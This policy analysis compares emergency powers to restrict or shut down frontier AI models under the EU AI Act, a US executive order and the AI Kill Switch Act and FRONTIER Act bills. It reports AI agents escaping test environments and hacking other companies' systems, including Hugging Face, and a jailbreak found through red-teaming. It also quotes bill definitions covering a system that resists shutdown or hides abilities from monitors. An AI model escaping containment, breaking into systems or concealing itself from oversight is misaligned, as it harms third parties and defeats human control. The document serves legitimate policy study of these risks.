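The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 93 allows it to ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

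The Commission may act where it is "necessary and appropriate", which is a loose standard. It can ask a company for risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, which means a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act attaches no such condition to withdrawal. Read literally, the Act requires more justification for asking a company to add a safeguard than for asking it to remove the model. A court would probably reject that result, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

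The Commission would normally take other steps before a withdrawal. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. A scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by warning the Commission of a specific risk. The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting promises legally binding.

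The Commission must give a provider its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for comment. In an urgent case it can act first and hear the provider afterwards, so a withdrawal within days looks legally possible, but the Act sets no timetable for one and nobody has tried one. A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The power covers the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking users in Europe, as OpenAI did in Italy. The duties for systemic-risk models also apply to open-weight models, but the provider can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning takes far less, so a request to the original provider would leave the makers of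 most fine-tuned models free to continue offering them.

Whether the Act covers accidents during testing is disputed. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought this exclusion protected OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape does not qualify.

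The lawyers' argument is much stronger for a model that no customer has ever used than for one already on sale in Europe. Once a model is on sale there, the Commission can cite Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use.

The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

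### What the US executive order leaves voluntary

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks AI developers to cooperate but binds only the government. Reviews of new models and industry participation in a new clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). CISA is to issue binding directives to agencies on defending federal systems. A developer could refuse to show officials a model, release it and decline to withdraw it, all without violating the order.

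A voluntary scheme lets officials start at once, and engineers may share more with testers who can't punish them. Officials had reportedly tested Fable 5 before its release, but the scheme did not prevent the June emergency. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, wrote that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because it was not binding.

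Three days after the order, the administration issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, directing national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models could conflict with this directive unless developers needed a government key to shut down military copies.

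### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It has not become law.

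The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that includes one;
- it offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year.

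These conditions could cover a cloud reseller or the maker of a coding assistant as well as the developer. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue condition may have a gap. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means the particular model, Anthropic would not have been a covered company for Fable 5, and no new model would be covered until the year after its release at the earliest. If it means all of a company's large models together, Anthropic would probably have qualified. Lieu and Moran surely intended the second meaning. CISA could settle the point when it updates the definitions, which it must do within 90 days and then every year, but fixing the wording would be safer.

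### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
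- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second kind requires a disaster, while the third and fourth require no harm at all. For example, an AI office assistant might count as pursuing an unintended goal if it deleted old files to free up disk space when its operator had only asked for a list of them. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

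The word "occurred" limits the power to incidents that have already happened. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill would not let the Secretary act on that possibility alone. An official who learned that a model could design a dangerous virus would have to wait for one of the four kinds of incident.

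### Jailbreaks, escapes and downloaded weights

Lieu's office claims the bill addresses both of the summer's main incidents, the Fable 5 jailbreak and the escape of an OpenAI model. The bill's text only partly supports that claim.

The jailbreak would almost certainly not have justified an order, because Amazon's researchers found it while testing the model and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. If criminals had used the same jailbreak and caused $100 million in damage, the Secretary could have acted, but only afterward. The bill would have helped in a smaller way by requiring Anthropic to be able to suspend a pattern of use that the Secretary identified as risky. It would not have required Anthropic to suspend that use unless the Secretary ordered it to, which the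 Secretary could do only after an incident.

It is less clear whether the bill would apply to the OpenAI case. In July 2026 an AI agent built from a GPT model and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the model repository Hugging Face. OpenAI said this happened "during an internal evaluation" of the models' hacking abilities, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. That sounds like structured testing, which the bill would not cover.

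There is a good argument that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an agent inside another company's servers has left that environment. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit and that the evaluation was still running. They could add that the unreleased model might not be covered technology at all, because the company did not offer it to anyone. The exclusion is meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely, and that reason no longer holds once the behaviour reaches someone else's computers. Adding a sentence to the bill that ends the exclusion at that point would remove most of the doubt.

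Downloaded weights fall largely outside the bill. A company that publishes weights and offers no hosted service probably isn't covered. A company that does both, like the invented developer of Heron, would have to shut down its own servers but could do nothing about copies running on other people's machines. Most people running those copies would be exempt or far below the revenue threshold. A distilled model could also fall outside the bill because training it might cost much less than $100 million. CISA must consider how developers make weights available when it revises the definitions.

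### What happens after an order

An order could require the company to stop running the model, end all access, suspend particular users or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (records of how the system behaved), notify users and operators where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied.

Preserving the weights is sensible because it lets investigators study what went wrong and the company restore the model later. But someone could still steal the weights, so an order should also specify how to guard them. The duty to notify users fills a gap left by the June order, though a notice sent after the shutdown would come too late for AI agents in the middle of a task.

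CISA would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. This is a much stronger check than the self-reporting it mainly relied on for Ivanti devices. But the bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and CISA's standards for how to carry one out would be voluntary. CISA would have 180 days to publish those standards, compared with 90 days to make the shutdown capability compulsory.

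A company could petition the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The bill would also let the company ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days, without petitioning the Secretary first. Court review is the more meaningful safeguard because the Secretary would be reconsidering their own order.

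The bill's most serious omission is that it sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for restoration, and does not require the Secretary to state one. Anthropic had the same problem in June.

Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The larger penalty is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, but only about 15 percent of the daily revenue of one that takes in $50 billion. The main way to enforce the bill against the largest developers would be for the attorney general to ask a federal court to order compliance.

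A provision meant to forgive minor mistakes may weaken the bill further. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The provision may be aimed at paperwork errors, but in a law about software it could also cover a shutdown system that fails to work. Under that reading, a company could leave a dangerous model running for up to 30 days without penalty while it repaired the system.

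### Deployment corrections

The bill's section heading refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The term comes from *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams. The paper adapts incident-response methods from cybersecurity to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. The bill doesn't cite it, but the shared term and similar measures make its influence likely.

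O'Brien and his co-authors described ways a developer can respond without shutting a model down, such as blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing a capability or feature, or prohibiting a particular use. They divided the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. They also recommended that developers keep control over access to their models and agree in advance with business customers that such corrections may happen. The framework covers only models that people reach through a controlled interface, so it excludes open-weight models.

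Under the bill, CISA would have to consider rules requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, cut its computing power, disable a capability, suspend it, or move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The measures could apply on evidence of a "credible risk", before any incident.

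However, CISA only has to consider them, and the actions listed for emergency orders do not include returning to an earlier version. The Secretary could probably still order this, since the list is not exhaustive. The list should mention it explicitly, because airlines fixed the A320 quickly by reinstalling older software. Anthropic's eventual solution for Fable 5, which sends only blocked requests to an older model, was also a graduated correction.

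### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce instead. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead its six sponsors, and two House committees received it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. These thresholds are higher than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, but a foreseeable and material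 risk of such harm is enough.

The bill also defines "imminent" broadly, as a "present or impending" risk, and a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. A Secretary could argue that any model able to help build a biological weapon meets that test from the day it exists.

This bill handles testing better because its definition of catastrophic risk does not exclude red-teaming and it covers internal use. Both the Amazon report and the OpenAI escape could therefore have led to an order, but the Secretary would still have had to show a risk on the required scale. A few minor, already known software flaws would hardly have met that requirement, though a model breaking into another company's servers comes closer.

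Anthropic's defence that other models could do the same would have had mixed success. The bill excludes information that the public can get in similar form elsewhere, but a rival chatbot's answers would not count because the source must be "other than a foundation model". A separate part of the definition covers only weapons assistance that "is not publicly available", and Anthropic could have argued that an open-weight model like Kimi makes such assistance available to everyone.

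The procedure has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand unless the danger is too urgent. The developer can request a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary has the burden of justifying the order and must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings.

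Every order must state the conditions for ending it and describe any corrective action that would help meet them. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions, and must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it. These rules would have removed much of Anthropic's uncertainty in June.

FRONTIER's weakness is that courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would have ended with four weeks of the provisional stage remaining. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go to court immediately but sets no expiry date. A better law would combine immediate access to a court with FRONTIER's expiry dates and restoration conditions.

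### Derivatives under the FRONTIER Act

An emergency order would automatically apply to any model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the named model. It would also apply to models trained substantially on the named model's answers, but only those developed after the order. A company that finished training such a model before the order could keep using it unless the Secretary named it separately.

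The larger limit is that the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A cloud reseller would probably have to stop serving the model. A hospital that downloaded Heron a year earlier and fine-tuned it on its own would not be acting in concert with anyone, so it would have no duty to switch off its model, even though the model would be on the list.

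Penalties run to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who deliberately violates an order, or deliberately gets someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also highlights a duty for independent verifiers, private organisations that would examine the largest developers' safety measures. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

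The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule seems designed to prevent another improvised order. But a future Secretary could argue that it does not apply by citing a different reason, such as possible use by foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick's letter cited. A developer could sue on the ground that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, though that would be hard to prove quickly.

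### The November proposals

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models during testing because of the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill's July text would let officials stop a dangerous internal test, but a containment requirement could prevent a model from escaping.

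The November revision would add an Office of AI Security, penalties for near misses, and reporting of incidents that involve critical infrastructure or deception by a model, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog. If companies are penalized for having a near miss rather than for failing to report it, they will have a reason to conceal near misses, which are valuable warnings.

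The revision also reportedly treats federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. The July version would have blocked new state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for AI developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised that restriction and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with civil penalties and freedom for states to go further. If the final text keeps "serious and immediate danger", the test would be stricter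 than FRONTIER's "present or impending" risk, because the danger would have to be immediate. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the wording.

A day earlier, California had released recommendations that included a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI objects that neither California nor the SAFE AI sponsors has explained what evidence would justify such an order. The criticism is fair where a proposal is only an outline. The two July bills do define what would trigger an order, but their problems show how much depends on the exact wording.

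### Are existing powers enough?

Officials who favor a general power can point to June, when the Commerce Department got a same-day shutdown and better safeguards without a new law, a finding of past harm or a public hearing. Congress works slowly, and a definition based on training costs or computing power may be out of date before a bill passes. A general power held by officials who can see classified intelligence adapts more easily. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a similar argument to Congress in July.

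The shutdown was fast, but it was complete only because Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality. A developer that had already verified citizenship could have kept serving Americans, including any who were criminals. Export controls are also poorly suited to a model that endangers people from inside its developer's laboratory, because that danger may involve no foreigner and no export. A company willing to fight in court might also have won, because the legal theory was doubtful.

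Those who want a statute object mainly to the lack of rules. The Institute for Law & AI takes no position on whether restricting Fable 5 was wise, but argues that it is a serious problem in itself when a government is caught by surprise and relies on ill-suited powers, with "no due process for the affected company". Lieu's office similarly complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law".

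Anthropic also wants binding rules. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Such tests would give officials evidence before a crisis and developers a standard they could meet. Both bills cover only companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or an enormous training run, which addresses much of the possible objection that expensive testing favours a rich company over its smaller competitors.

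A coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) went further in a September letter to Senate leaders, asking for safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, with compulsory independent audits. Government standards could lag behind the technology or lock in today's methods. Annual revisions, which the AI Kill Switch Act requires for its definitions, would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

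Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to build in a shutdown capability. The result provides little evidence about who voters think should be allowed to use it.

### Favouritism, central control and allies

The most serious objection to any federal shutdown power is that officials could use it to punish companies they dislike. Just Security describes widespread suspicion that senior officials pick favourites for personal and political reasons. That suspicion has some basis, since Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. In the Cato Institute's view, the June order applied an untried tool ad hoc after an unclear and debatable evaluation.

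Supporters of a statute reply that officials already have this power in practice and that written rules would restrain it. Under FRONTIER, a Secretary would have to give reasons, carry the burden of proof at a hearing and send the order to Congress within three days. An official acting out of spite would find that harder than writing a two-provision letter. But this argument is weaker for the first 45 days, when a company could not bring an ordinary court challenge. If its product were offline for that long, the company could lose its customers even if it eventually won. Letting a judge review the evidence within a few days, while the order stayed in force, would protect companies without delaying an emergency response.

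Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the June order a significant escalation in the "centralization of control over advanced computation". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for encouraging the order. If the dangers are exaggerated, a permanent emergency power does harm for no benefit. The hacking of Hugging Face makes the dangers harder to dismiss altogether, since the victim was a real company. But it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is near, so it is a better argument for narrow triggers and expiry dates than for a general power.

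Dividing the power would be another way to limit it. California's proposal would give the state its own shutdown authority, and FRONTIER's July text would probably not have prevented that, because its ban on state rules did not mention emergency orders. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, should act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. That argument is reasonable for shutdowns in particular, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, and an order from Sacramento could cut off users in Ohio and Japan who have no vote in California. The states' best reply is that a second authority would be useful if a federal official refused to act for political reasons.

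Foreign users have the least protection under any of these plans. After the June order, the French politician Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". A statute with published criteria would make such a decision more predictable. FRONTIER would let the Secretary limit an order to certain people or uses, which could spare allied governments but would also allow an order that cut off only foreigners. Neither July bill gives an allied government a right to be consulted or to appeal, so a French ministry that relied on an American model would still need a second model ready.
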